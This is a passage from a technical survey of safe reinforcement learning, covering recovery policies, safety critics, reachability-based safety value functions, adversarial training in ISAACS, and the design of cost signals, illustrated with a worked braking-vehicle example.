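Relabelling also doesn't suit every learning algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy *off-policy*, which means it can learn from steps another policy produced. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO assume that the policy they are updating generated the data. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that relabelled steps bias such updates. Their method leaves the recovery steps out of the task policy's update but still counts the rewards that come after them. It also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, using only successful recoveries, so that the task policy learns to stay safe by itself.

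The difference was largest on a simulated four-legged "ant", where the recovery policy was poor and 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while the five other methods never did. One of the five was a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO, so the result is evidence against using relabelling with PPO, but little evidence about the original off-policy algorithm. SafeExplorer also needs a designer to specify the region in which the task policy may act, whereas Recovery RL learns it.

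### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In three navigation tasks, the agent received its position as input, and in a fourth task, a maze, it received only images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block, in one case while avoiding a moving arm. They also trained a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. They trained each method three times on the robot.

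The experiments compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations over all of training, with 1 added to both counts to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. The simulated comparison included a Lagrangian method, fixed penalties and SQRL, and nearly all the methods that used constraints had the same pretrained critic. The robot experiments compared Recovery RL only with the Lagrangian method and a learner with no constraints.

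A few violations can lower this ratio sharply. An agent with 200 successes scores about 100 if it has 1 violation and about 18 if it has 10. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that the other methods often completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations, so Recovery RL's large gains mostly reflect fewer violations. With the moving arm, Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the most successful alternative.

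The comparison with SQRL doesn't isolate the value of a recovery policy either. SQRL also trains its task policy to respect the constraint, so the two methods differ in more than one way.

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on the block-lifting task. Performance was much worse without pretraining, and the agent rarely completed the task without relabelling. Letting the critic and recovery policy continue to learn during the task mattered less. The algorithm still did well with 1,000 steps of recorded data instead of 20,000, but got significantly worse with fewer than 1,000.

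The table shows the share of violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. It leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, where violations almost never occurred.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
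| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually detected the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the agent could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. But their count doesn't distinguish a poor recovery policy from an alarm that came too late. If the alarm comes too late, a human can't help either, as with the vehicle at d = 0, v = 3. On the surgical robot, however, the critic missed the danger every time.

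### When the critic misses the danger

A critic can give a dangerous action a low risk score because its training data contains few similar cases. One remedy is to overestimate risk deliberately. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common in both. An action that the policy has only recently started choosing often keeps a higher score until the agent has tried it more.

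Like SQRL, this method has no recovery policy. It samples up to 100 actions from the task policy and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest score. In five simulated tasks with four training runs each, it reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

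Another remedy is to measure the critic's uncertainty separately. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses the same update rule as Recovery RL, but its network estimates both the risk and how well the training data support that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the support too weak. Shithil and Liu train the recovery policy in advance, from recordings of people steering the robot out of trouble, because a robot that experiments close to failure may break something.

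SEVI was tested on a robot arm that had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard, in three training sessions of three hours each. It averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 for an ordinary safety critic with the same recovery policy. Its final success rate was also higher, at 83% compared with 68%. With the uncertainty check removed, SEVI had 32 unsafe events, so most of the reduction in unsafe events came from that check.

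The check is worse at detecting danger in unfamiliar conditions. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI recognised 57% of unsafe runs, compared with 51% for the ordinary critic. It improved more on false alarms, which fell from 35% of safe runs to 9%.

SEVI also trains its task policy on the executed actions, without relabelling, and the policy still needed fewer interventions as training went on. Its experiment differs from Recovery RL's in too many ways for us to tell why only Recovery RL needed relabelling.

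### Predicting a crash and asking whether rescue is possible

Recovery RL's critic evaluates the mixture of task and recovery policies that the agent actually follows. It therefore estimates how likely this agent is to crash, whereas a state is in the safe set if at least one policy could prevent a crash from there.

The difference is visible when the recovery policy is weak. Suppose a half-trained recovery policy brakes with probability 0.8 on each step and otherwise holds its speed. The vehicle holds its speed at v = 3 for one step, and the recovery policy keeps control after that. The table compares the undiscounted crash probability under this policy with that under a policy that always brakes.

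| Distance before holding | State after the step | Crash probability if recovery always brakes | Crash probability if recovery brakes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | d = 2, v = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 metres | d = 3, v = 3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 metres | d = 5, v = 3 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 9 metres | d = 6, v = 3 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 metres | d = 7, v = 3 | 0 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.1, a filter with the better recovery policy lets the vehicle hold its speed 6 metres from the wall, while one with the half-trained policy requires 10 metres. The brakes and the wall are the same, but the weaker recovery policy enlarges the region that the critic marks as dangerous. In Recovery RL itself, the task policy can enlarge this region further, because the critic's estimate also includes the risks that the task policy takes while it is in control.

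The critic's high score is correct here, because the filter should intervene early if the only available recovery policy often fails to brake. But a designer can't tell from the score alone whether no policy could recover from the state or this one needs more training. The first is a reason to avoid the state, and the second is a reason to improve the policy.

Training data can exaggerate the danger even more. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that early in training, the agent acts almost at random. If the critic learns from those runs, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on recent runs in which the filter was already rejecting risky actions. The critic then learns what happens after a cautious action when the agent stays cautious.

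An older method, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), bases the decision to switch on an evaluation of the recovery policy alone. It trains a task policy together with a *reset policy*, which tries to return the robot to its starting state. If the reset policy earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted Q-value is the probability that it will succeed. The robot abandons its attempt at the task when the proposed action's Q-value is too low. On a simulated task in which an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

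The robot may act in a larger region as the reset policy improves. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether *any* policy could return from a given state. Their algorithm labels a state irreversible if the reset policy fails a set number of times, and a person then resets the robot. A weak reset policy can therefore cause a reversible state to be labeled irreversible.

Returning to the start is also a stricter requirement than staying safe. The toy vehicle has no reverse gear, so a reset policy could never undo its first metre of movement, even though the vehicle can stop safely. Because full resets can be impractical, Thananjeyan and colleagues aimed only for a nearby safe state.

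Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also judge only the backup policy, and they make the test stricter when the outcome is uncertain. They first train a backup policy to minimise total cost. The filter then chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

(1/β) · log(average of exp(β · V)) ≤ ξ.

V is the backup policy's expected total cost from the next state, ξ is the limit, and β determines how much weight the filter gives to bad outcomes. Suppose the road ahead is icy with probability 0.1, and V is 1 on ice and 0 otherwise. The average of V is 0.1, but the left-hand side is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 10, and it approaches the worst case of 1 as β grows.

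If every failure state has a cost of at least ξ̄ and the condition holds, the probability of exceeding ξ̄ on the next step is at most exp(−β(ξ̄ − ξ)). With β = 10 and a gap of 0.5 between the limits ξ̄ and ξ, this bound is about 0.7%. Over 100 steps, however, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to about 51%.

Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and an uncertain body mass. The cost increased with forward speed, which encouraged the backup policy to run backwards. A higher β reduced speed-limit violations but also reduced reward. If β is too high, even the backup policy's action fails the test, leaving no permitted action.

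These methods each evaluate a policy that the agent already has, though they differ in which one. To estimate whether rescue is possible, a critic would have to use the score of the least risky next action in its update rule, instead of the average over next actions.

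## How can reinforcement learning find the states that can still be saved?

*Reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory, tests whether a state can still be saved. It assumes that the agent does everything it can to stay safe and computes how close to failure the agent still comes. If the agent fails even then, no policy can save that state. Control engineers solve the problem on a grid of states, which works only for small systems. Reinforcement learning can estimate the answer for much larger ones.

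### The closest approach to failure

The calculation starts from a *margin function* g(s), which gives the signed distance from state s to the failure set and is negative inside it. For the vehicle, g is d, the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to stay safe:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(s_t)).

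The safe set contains exactly the states with V(s) ≥ 0. (From here on, V and Q measure safety and no longer reward.)

The vehicle cannot reverse, so its smallest margin is its distance from the wall when it finally stops. That distance is largest under full braking, which covers v(v − 1)/2 metres:

V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

At d = 8, v = 3, the value is 5 because the vehicle can stop with 5 metres to spare. At d = 3, v = 3, the value is 0, and at d = 0, v = 3, it is −3 because the vehicle needs 3 more metres to stop than it has. The sign matches the stopping-distance rule, and the size shows how much room the vehicle has to spare or how much it lacks.

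Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, distinguished "games of kind", which a player wins or loses, from "games of degree", which have a score. Hsu and colleagues explain in their review of safety filters that any game of kind can be turned into a game of degree, and that optimal play in the game of degree is also optimal in the original game. Keeping the vehicle from crashing is a game of kind. An agent that maximises its smallest distance from the wall plays the corresponding game of degree, and it avoids the crash whenever possible.

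Adding up the margins, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with rewards, can rank a run that crashes above one that stays safe. Distances of 5, 5, 5 and −1 metres total 14, while four steps at 1 metre total 4. The minimum is −1 for the run that crashes and 1 for the safe run.

### The safety Bellman equation

A *Bellman equation* relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. For rewards, it is

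V(s) = max over a of (r(s, a) + γV(s′)).

For safety, the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. The agent cannot change the present margin, so it can only choose the action with the best next state:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Nothing that happens after a crash can make up for it in the safety equation, whereas the reward equation allows a large later reward to offset a bad step.

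We can solve the safety equation by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. After k rounds, V(s) is the smallest margin over the next k steps under the best policy.

| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, v = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 5, v = 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| d = 3, v = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 2, v = 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
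| d = 0, v = 3 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

For d = 3, v = 3, the first round compares the starting values of the three possible next states, which are 1 for braking, 0 for holding and −1 for accelerating. The best is 1, which is lower than the present margin of 3, so the value becomes 1. By the second round, the value of the state after braking has fallen to 0, so the value for d = 3, v = 3 also falls to 0. The state d = 2, v = 3 still looks safe after one round, but its value turns negative in the second. At speed v, the values stop changing after v − 1 rounds, because a braking vehicle moves no further after v − 1 steps.

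The same procedure works for any system with a known model, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) used a grid of about 91 million values to solve the problem for a simulated race car with five variables. At the same resolution, about 39 points per variable, a system with 18 variables would need more than 10²⁸ values.

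### Why the equation needs a discount

The next step is to replace the grid with a neural network that learns V from experience, as Q-learning does. This exposes a defect in the safety Bellman equation that does not appear in the grid calculation because that calculation starts from V = g.

Suppose the network initially assigns a value of −100 to every state. A vehicle that has stopped 5 metres from the wall should have a value of 5. Each update takes the minimum of 5 and the best next value, which is −100, so the value never changes. If the vehicle stays where it is, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, and every number up to 5 satisfies it.

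Q-learning for rewards avoids this problem because its update is a *contraction*. If two sets of guesses differ by at most Δ before an update, they differ by at most γΔ afterwards, so all starting guesses converge to the same answer. The undiscounted safety update can leave the difference at Δ.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version that restores the contraction:

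V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

This can be read as the run ending after each step with probability 1 − γ; if it ends, only the present margin counts. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that this equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues used the equation on systems with up to 18 state variables.

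With γ = 0.9, the first update raises the stopped vehicle's value from −100 to 0.5 − 90 = −89.5. Each update shrinks the error by a tenth, and the value becomes positive after 29 updates. Reaching a positive value takes 14 updates at γ = 0.8, 303 at γ = 0.99 and about three million at γ = 0.999999. A low discount factor speeds up learning, but it gives too little weight to distant failures and can make a state that can no longer be saved look safe.

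The usual compromise is to raise γ during training. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) did this in several experiments in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. They started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of training, up to a limit of 0.999999. The average length of an imagined run, 1/(1 − γ), grew from 5 steps to a million. When they started at 0.99, convergence was extremely slow and the network did not learn the values well. Raising γ gradually helps because each stage starts from values that are already roughly right and has much less error to remove.

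The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another discounted version, whose tighter contraction can make it converge faster. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives one that preserves the link between the value function and reachability.

### One function for both halves of the filter

A filter has to judge actions as well as states. Let Q(s, a) be the safety value of the state that action a leads to. For the learned version, each update moves Q(s, a) towards

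(1 − γ) g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

This function defines both the monitor and the recovery policy. The monitor allows an action if its Q-value is at least 0, and the recovery policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The table gives the undiscounted values for the vehicle at speed 3, whose task policy always proposes to hold.

| Distance | Q of braking | Q of holding | Q of accelerating | What the filter does |
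|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 5 | 2 | −2 | lets it hold |
| 5 metres | 2 | −1 | −5 | brakes |
| 3 metres | 0 | −3 | −7 | brakes |
| 2 metres | −1 | −4 | −8 | brakes, too late |

The safety Q-function uses the best next action, while Recovery RL's critic averages over the likely ones. If the agent tries every action often enough during training, the learned Q-function does not depend on how recklessly the agent behaved.

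That advantage is weaker when there are too many actions to compare, as with a continuous steering angle. A second network, the *actor*, then learns to propose the best action, and the update uses the value of the proposed action instead of the true maximum. If the actor is poor, states that a better one could save will seem impossible to save. However, training does push the actor towards the best recovery action, with no task reward to favour other actions.

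Training the monitor and the recovery policy together also matches the timing of the handover to the recovery policy's ability. At speed 3, a monitor designed for immediate braking would hand over control 3 metres from the wall, and a recovery policy that waits one step before braking would crash. When each action's score depends on what the recovery policy can do next, the monitor learns to hand over control to the slow policy at 6 metres, and can reduce that distance to 3 as the policy improves.

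Pandya and colleagues saw the effect of a mismatch in their driving simulation, where a good recovery policy hardly helped the next-step classifier. They had trained this policy to imitate an ideal filter with access to the exact state of the simulation. When the policy made every decision itself, it reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs, compared with 85.2% for the ideal filter. The filter they trained with a discounted safety equation had the highest success rate with every agent they tested. This comparison is clear evidence against next-step labels, but weaker evidence for training the monitor and recovery policy together, because nobody paired the imitating policy with a separately trained monitor that looked further ahead.

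### Reaching a target as well as avoiding failure

The vehicle that has stopped 5 metres from the wall has a safety value of 5 if it stays there and 4 if it starts to move. A recovery policy that maximises this value will therefore keep the vehicle still forever. This is acceptable if the recovery policy acts only briefly before the task policy takes over again, but a delivery robot trained only on this objective would never make a delivery.

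Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues add a target that the agent must reach without failing on the way. They define a second margin ℓ(s), which is positive inside the target and negative outside. (Their paper reverses all the signs.) The *reach-avoid* value satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

The inner maximum credits the agent for being in the target now or reaching it later. The outer minimum caps that credit at the current safety margin, so reaching the target after a crash does not count.

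Suppose the vehicle has to come within 2 metres of the wall, so that ℓ = 2 − d. If it stays at 5 metres, it scores −3, so standing still now counts as a failure. If it moves forward at speed 1 until d = 1, its target margin and its smallest safety margin are both 1, so it scores 1.

Solving the two problems separately would not work. If a drone can reach its landing pad only by crossing a no-fly zone, it can land or stay out of the zone, but not both.

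The choice of target also matters for safety, because the reach-avoid value ignores what happens after arrival. At d = 5, v = 4, the vehicle needs 6 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid crashing. But if it holds its speed, it passes through d = 1 on the next step, so the state's reach-avoid value is 1. For lasting safety, the target should be a state where the agent can remain, such as at rest near the wall.

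The discounted reach-avoid equation follows the same pattern as before:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ g(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

In the reach-avoid problem, discounting makes the value too pessimistic, because an imagined run that ends early gives the agent no credit for a target it would have reached later. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that for any discount factor γ below 1, the states with an acceptable value all belong to the true reach-avoid set, and that this region grows towards the full set as γ approaches 1. The proof covers only the exact solution, so a neural network's estimate can still be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

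They compared this objective with an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties, using a simulated particle that always moves upwards and can only steer left or right. With a suitable penalty, the sum also produced reasonable policies, but their paths often came close to the obstacles. With two thin obstacles, policies trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the middle of the map, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded nearly everywhere success was possible. Different discount factors, 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid, may explain part of the gap.

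### Training against an adversary

So far, each action has led to one next state. Suppose instead that the road is icy, and the vehicle slides an extra metre with probability ½ on each step in which it moves. At d = 4, v = 3, braking involves two moving steps and covers 3 metres without any sliding. The vehicle therefore stops 1 metre from the wall with probability ¼, exactly at the wall with probability ½, and 1 metre inside it with probability ¼. If the Bellman equation averages over the possible next states, the value is 0, so the monitor accepts the state even though the vehicle has a ¼ chance of crashing.

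One remedy is to estimate a probability instead of an average margin. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a discounted value function that gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. The other remedy is to assume the worst. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances u, and an adversary chooses among them:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of (min over u of V(s′)) }.

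This is the discrete-time *Isaacs equation*. The adversary moves second, so it can respond to the agent's action. On the icy road, it always makes the vehicle slide, which adds v − 1 metres to the stopping distance. At speed 3, the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop instead of 3.

ISAACS learns an approximate solution by training three networks: a driver that chooses the car's actions, an adversary that chooses the disturbances, and a critic that estimates the resulting safety value. Training starts with a driver trained without disturbances and an adversary trained against that driver. The two then train against each other in simulation, the driver to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary to lower it. The adversary and the critic update more often than the driver, so that the adversary can find the current driver's weaknesses before the driver changes again.

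A driver that always trains against the same adversary may learn only to beat that one. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of earlier drivers and adversaries. At regular intervals, it plays them against each other, drops the weakest, and makes the adversaries with the most wins more likely to appear in training. However, ISAACS does not guarantee that its three networks converge. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a later method that accounts for how each network's update affects the others, and proves that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium.

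Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested ISAACS on the race car, which had to avoid obstacles on a straight road while disturbances acted on its position, speed and steering. They chose a system with only five variables so that they could compare the results with the exact solution. The ISAACS driver was far more robust to the worst disturbances than one trained with random disturbances, which prepare a driver for the average case. But it still lost control from 10.4% of the states from which an optimal driver could have kept the car safe. The critic erred mostly on the side of caution, misclassifying 20.4% of safe states as unsafe and 1.4% of unsafe states as safe.

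### Reading the value or simulating the rescue

There are two ways to build a monitor after training. A *value-based* monitor computes Q(s, a) and checks its sign. This takes one pass through a network and no model of the world, but any error in the network becomes an error in the filter. A *rollout-based* monitor instead simulates the rescue, like the vehicle's monitor that needed no formula.

The two monitors can give different results for the same action because the learned value estimates what the best possible recovery policy would achieve, while the simulation shows what the available one achieves.

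Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues call the learned policy an "untrusted oracle" because the filter can use its suggestions without relying on its predictions. In one of their tests, a simulated car moved at constant speed inside a circle and had to steer into a smaller one. The learned value sometimes predicted success where the car's own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% for a car that could turn sharply and 7.9% for one that could not. Simulating the policy first reduced the rate to zero, because the test ran in the same simulator.

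Disturbances make simulation harder, because a single simulated run covers only one possible future. ISAACS trains an adversary to choose the disturbances. A weak driver only makes the filter too cautious, but an adversary that misses the worst disturbance makes the filter accept an unsafe action. For example, if the adversary made the vehicle slide only on the first step, the vehicle could brake from d = 4, v = 3 to a stop exactly at the wall, and the monitor would approve. In the race-car tests, simulation against the learned adversary wrongly classified as safe 12% of the states from which the driver would fail under the true worst-case disturbances.

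ISAACS therefore offers a stricter check that uses the learned driver but not the learned adversary. The check first simulates the rescue without disturbances. For each step, it then computes a region containing every state the car could reach under any allowed disturbance while a simple controller steers it back towards the simulated path. The proposed action passes only if all of these regions are clear of obstacles. From d = 4, v = 3 on the icy road, the car could be between 1 and 2 metres from the wall after one braking step and between −1 and 1 metres after two, so the monitor would reject the state.

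If the check looks H steps ahead, a pass guarantees safety for H + 1 steps, as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed limits. When a later check fails, the filter follows the last rescue plan that passed. The guarantee becomes permanent if every plan ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as at rest.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac compared the monitors from 395 starting states, with the exact worst-case adversary attacking the car. They chose states from which the task policy alone would fail but the learned recovery policy could keep the car safe, so the failures reflect monitor errors more than poor driving.

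| Monitor | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Learned value, threshold 0 | 94% |
| Learned value, threshold 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulation against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Check against all allowed disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

Raising the threshold on the learned value worked as well as the strict check and led to about as many interventions. But finding the right threshold took trial and error, which is difficult before a real system is in use, and no theorem guarantees the result. Simulation against the learned adversary led to fewer interventions than either method but allowed a few failures.

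Oh and colleagues made a similar comparison without an adversary. They trained one recovery policy and safety value function for a simulated car, built a rollout-based filter and a value-based filter from them, and used each filter to protect a new task policy while it learned. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. The rollout-based filter could run a simulator at every step, and the car was safe whenever it had stopped. Many agents lack these advantages.

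## What should the cost signal measure?

Distance to failure is the most informative cost signal, but it is hard to define for many failures. The alternatives are to mark only whether a failure has occurred or to learn the cost from people's judgements. The choice of signal affects which dangerous states a filter misses. The discount factor does too, and it can make a filter classify an unrecoverable state as safe even when the cost signal is correct.

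### Three signals for one unrecoverable state

Suppose the vehicle is at d = 14, v = 6. It needs 15 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever it does. With full braking, it is 9, 5, 2 and 0 metres from the wall after the first four steps, and 1 metre inside the wall after the fifth.

A *next-step label* marks an action as unsafe only if it causes a crash immediately. Even if the vehicle accelerates from here, it will still be 7 metres from the wall after the step, so the label marks every action as safe.

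A *0/1 cost* is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. As in Recovery RL, the critic estimates the discounted sum of these costs. With the crash five steps away, a perfect critic gives braking a score of γ⁵, which is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.17 at γ = 0.7. A monitor with a threshold of 0.3 therefore detects the danger only at the higher of these two discount factors. At γ = 0.7, it can detect crashes at most three steps away, because 0.7³ is 0.34 and 0.7⁴ is 0.24.

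The distance signal uses the margin function g = d in the discounted safety equation:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

We can calculate the scores backwards from the crash. The fifth braking step leads to d = −1, where the vehicle stays, so its score is −1. The fourth leads to d = 0, so its score is (1 − γ) × 0 + γ × (−1), or −0.9 at γ = 0.9. The table gives the scores for the earlier steps, back to the present.

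| Braking step | Distance after the step | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.61 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 9 | +0.86 | −0.80 |

A monitor that allows every action scoring at least 0 therefore approves the state at γ = 0.9 and rejects it at γ = 0.99. The table below compares all three signals.

| Signal | Discount factor | Score for braking at d = 14, v = 6 | Monitor's decision |
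|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step label | none | no crash | safe (wrong) |
| 0/1 cost, threshold 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.59 | unsafe |
| 0/1 cost, threshold 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.17 | safe (wrong) |
| Distance, threshold 0 | 0.9 | +0.86 | safe (wrong) |
| Distance, threshold 0 | 0.99 | −0.80 | unsafe |

By this point no filter can prevent the crash. One step earlier, at d = 20, v = 6, the vehicle could still have braked in time, but it held its speed. The distance signal gives that action a score of +2.17 at γ = 0.9 and −0.65 at γ = 0.99, so only the filter with γ = 0.99 would have prevented the crash.

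The reason for the error is easier to see if we write out the score for braking at d = 14 in full:

9 − 4γ − 3γ² − 2γ³ − γ⁴.

The vehicle has 9 metres left after the first step and then loses 4, 3, 2 and 1. The 9 metres count in full, but at γ = 0.9 the last metre, which causes the crash, counts for only 0.66. The score turns negative once γ exceeds about 0.948. Faster vehicles need a higher γ. At d = 44, v = 10, the vehicle is again 1 metre short of its stopping distance, and even γ = 0.99 gives braking a score of +0.18. This is a good reason to raise the discount factor almost to 1 during training, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues did.

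Raising the threshold instead does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.9, braking at d = 3, v = 3 is safe and scores 0.1, while braking at d = 14, v = 6 is hopeless and scores 0.86. Any threshold high enough to reject the hopeless state also rejects the safe one.

The 0/1 cost is better in this respect because discounting shrinks the scores of unrecoverable states but doesn't push them below those of safe states. If the recovery policy and the critic are perfect, every safe state scores 0 and every unrecoverable state scores more, so a low enough threshold separates them. But real critics make errors, and a recovery policy that sometimes fails also gives safe states positive scores, so a very low threshold produces many false alarms.

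A designer can also keep the distance signal but cap it. If every distance above 1 metre counts as 1, the margins along the braking path are 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1. The score at γ = 0.9 is then −0.39, and its negative sign correctly indicates a crash. The cap leaves the failure set unchanged and only stops a large margin now from outweighing a small crash later.

### Marking failures or measuring distance

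A 0/1 cost is easy to provide, because it only requires someone to recognise a failure, but it is hard to train with. A vehicle that ends up 1 metre inside the wall has the same cost as one 10 metres inside, so braking a little harder does not lower the cost unless it prevents the crash. Lederer and colleagues note that a 0/1 cost is valid in principle for their filter but gives the learning algorithm uninformative gradients. They recommend costs that rise gradually, although these can make the estimated safe set smaller than necessary.

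Current benchmarks use both binary and graded costs. CRAX, the collection of tasks by Tomilin and colleagues, assigns a 0/1 cost to each of exceeding a speed limit, leaving a permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb. The cost of entering a hazard region can grow with depth, and the cost of rising above a height limit grows with height. But even these graded costs are 0 until the violation begins, so a robot 1 centimetre from a hazard has the same cost as one on the other side of the room. A margin function distinguishes between safe states as well as between violations, so it can provide useful information before the first failure.

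Some failures have an obvious margin, meaning a measurable distance from failure. If a shopping assistant must leave its user enough money to live on, Pandya and colleagues suggest using the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. They define failure by what happens to the account, not by what the agent writes, so two purchases at the same price reduce the margin equally even if they are worded differently. A leaked password has no such obvious margin. A designer could invent one, such as the number of people who have access to the file, but the filter would then learn to limit that number, not necessarily to prevent leaks.

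### Changing the cost by hand and by evolution

In 2023, researchers still mostly trained constrained policies on costs that were 0 except during a violation. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that CPO and the Lagrangian method kept violating constraints on a simulated navigation task, even after training had settled with a cost budget of 0. They tried changing the budget and then the cost itself.

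| Change | Effect on CPO | Effect on the Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of −0.1 | almost no violations, much less reward | no different from a budget of 0 |
| Budget of −1 | no violations, much less reward | no different from a budget of 0 |
| Cost for the distance moved towards an obstacle | no violations, much less reward | almost no violations, good reward |
| The same, with credit for moving away | violations continue | violations continue |
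| Cost of 1 for every step that does not increase the distance | no violations, very large loss of reward | almost no violations, very large loss of reward |
| Safety margin three times as wide | no violations, less reward than with the evolved cost | no violations, less reward than with the evolved cost |
| Evolved cost | no violations, some loss of reward | no violations, some loss of reward |

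No policy can meet a negative budget if costs are never negative. CPO therefore treats every policy as over budget and keeps making updates that only reduce cost. He et al. explain that the Lagrangian method applies roughly the same penalty whether the budget is zero or slightly negative.

Giving credit for moving away from a hazard fails because the credit cancels the cost of approaching it. Without discounting, the total cost is the robot's starting distance from the hazard minus its final distance, so the robot can drive through the hazard and cancel the whole cost by driving away again.

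AutoCost searches for a better cost automatically. It starts with 50 random neural networks, each with only 41 parameters, that convert the robot's obstacle-sensor readings into an extra cost. It trains a CPO agent and a Lagrangian agent with each network and keeps the 10% of networks that lead to the fewest violations. If more than 10% lead to no violations, it keeps those with the highest reward. It then randomly changes the survivors' parameters and repeats the process.

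The best network adds a cost in a ring around each hazard. Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to 0, but actual violations did fall to 0, because the agents incurred the remaining cost in the ring. A hand-widened margin works for the same reason. Agents trained with the evolved ring earned more reward than those trained with the threefold margin, probably because the search also selected for reward.

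He and colleagues then used the same network, without further search, on tasks with other goals, obstacles and robots. The network again led to zero violations, except with CPO on a four-legged robot, where CPO had failed to learn the task. The network depends on that simulator's sensors, so other settings would need a new search, with two agents trained for every candidate.

A fixed ring is a crude substitute for the safe set. The toy vehicle needs 1 metre to stop at speed 2 and 15 metres at speed 6, so a ring wide enough for speed 6 would keep the vehicle much too far away at speed 2. The evolved cost cannot adjust for this because its inputs do not include the robot's speed. The safety value function avoids this problem because it accounts for speed.

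### Learning the cost from people

If nobody can write down the cost, people can judge examples instead. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show an evaluator a run, or a segment of one, and ask only whether anything unsafe happened. Their algorithm, RLSF, must then infer which states were responsible.

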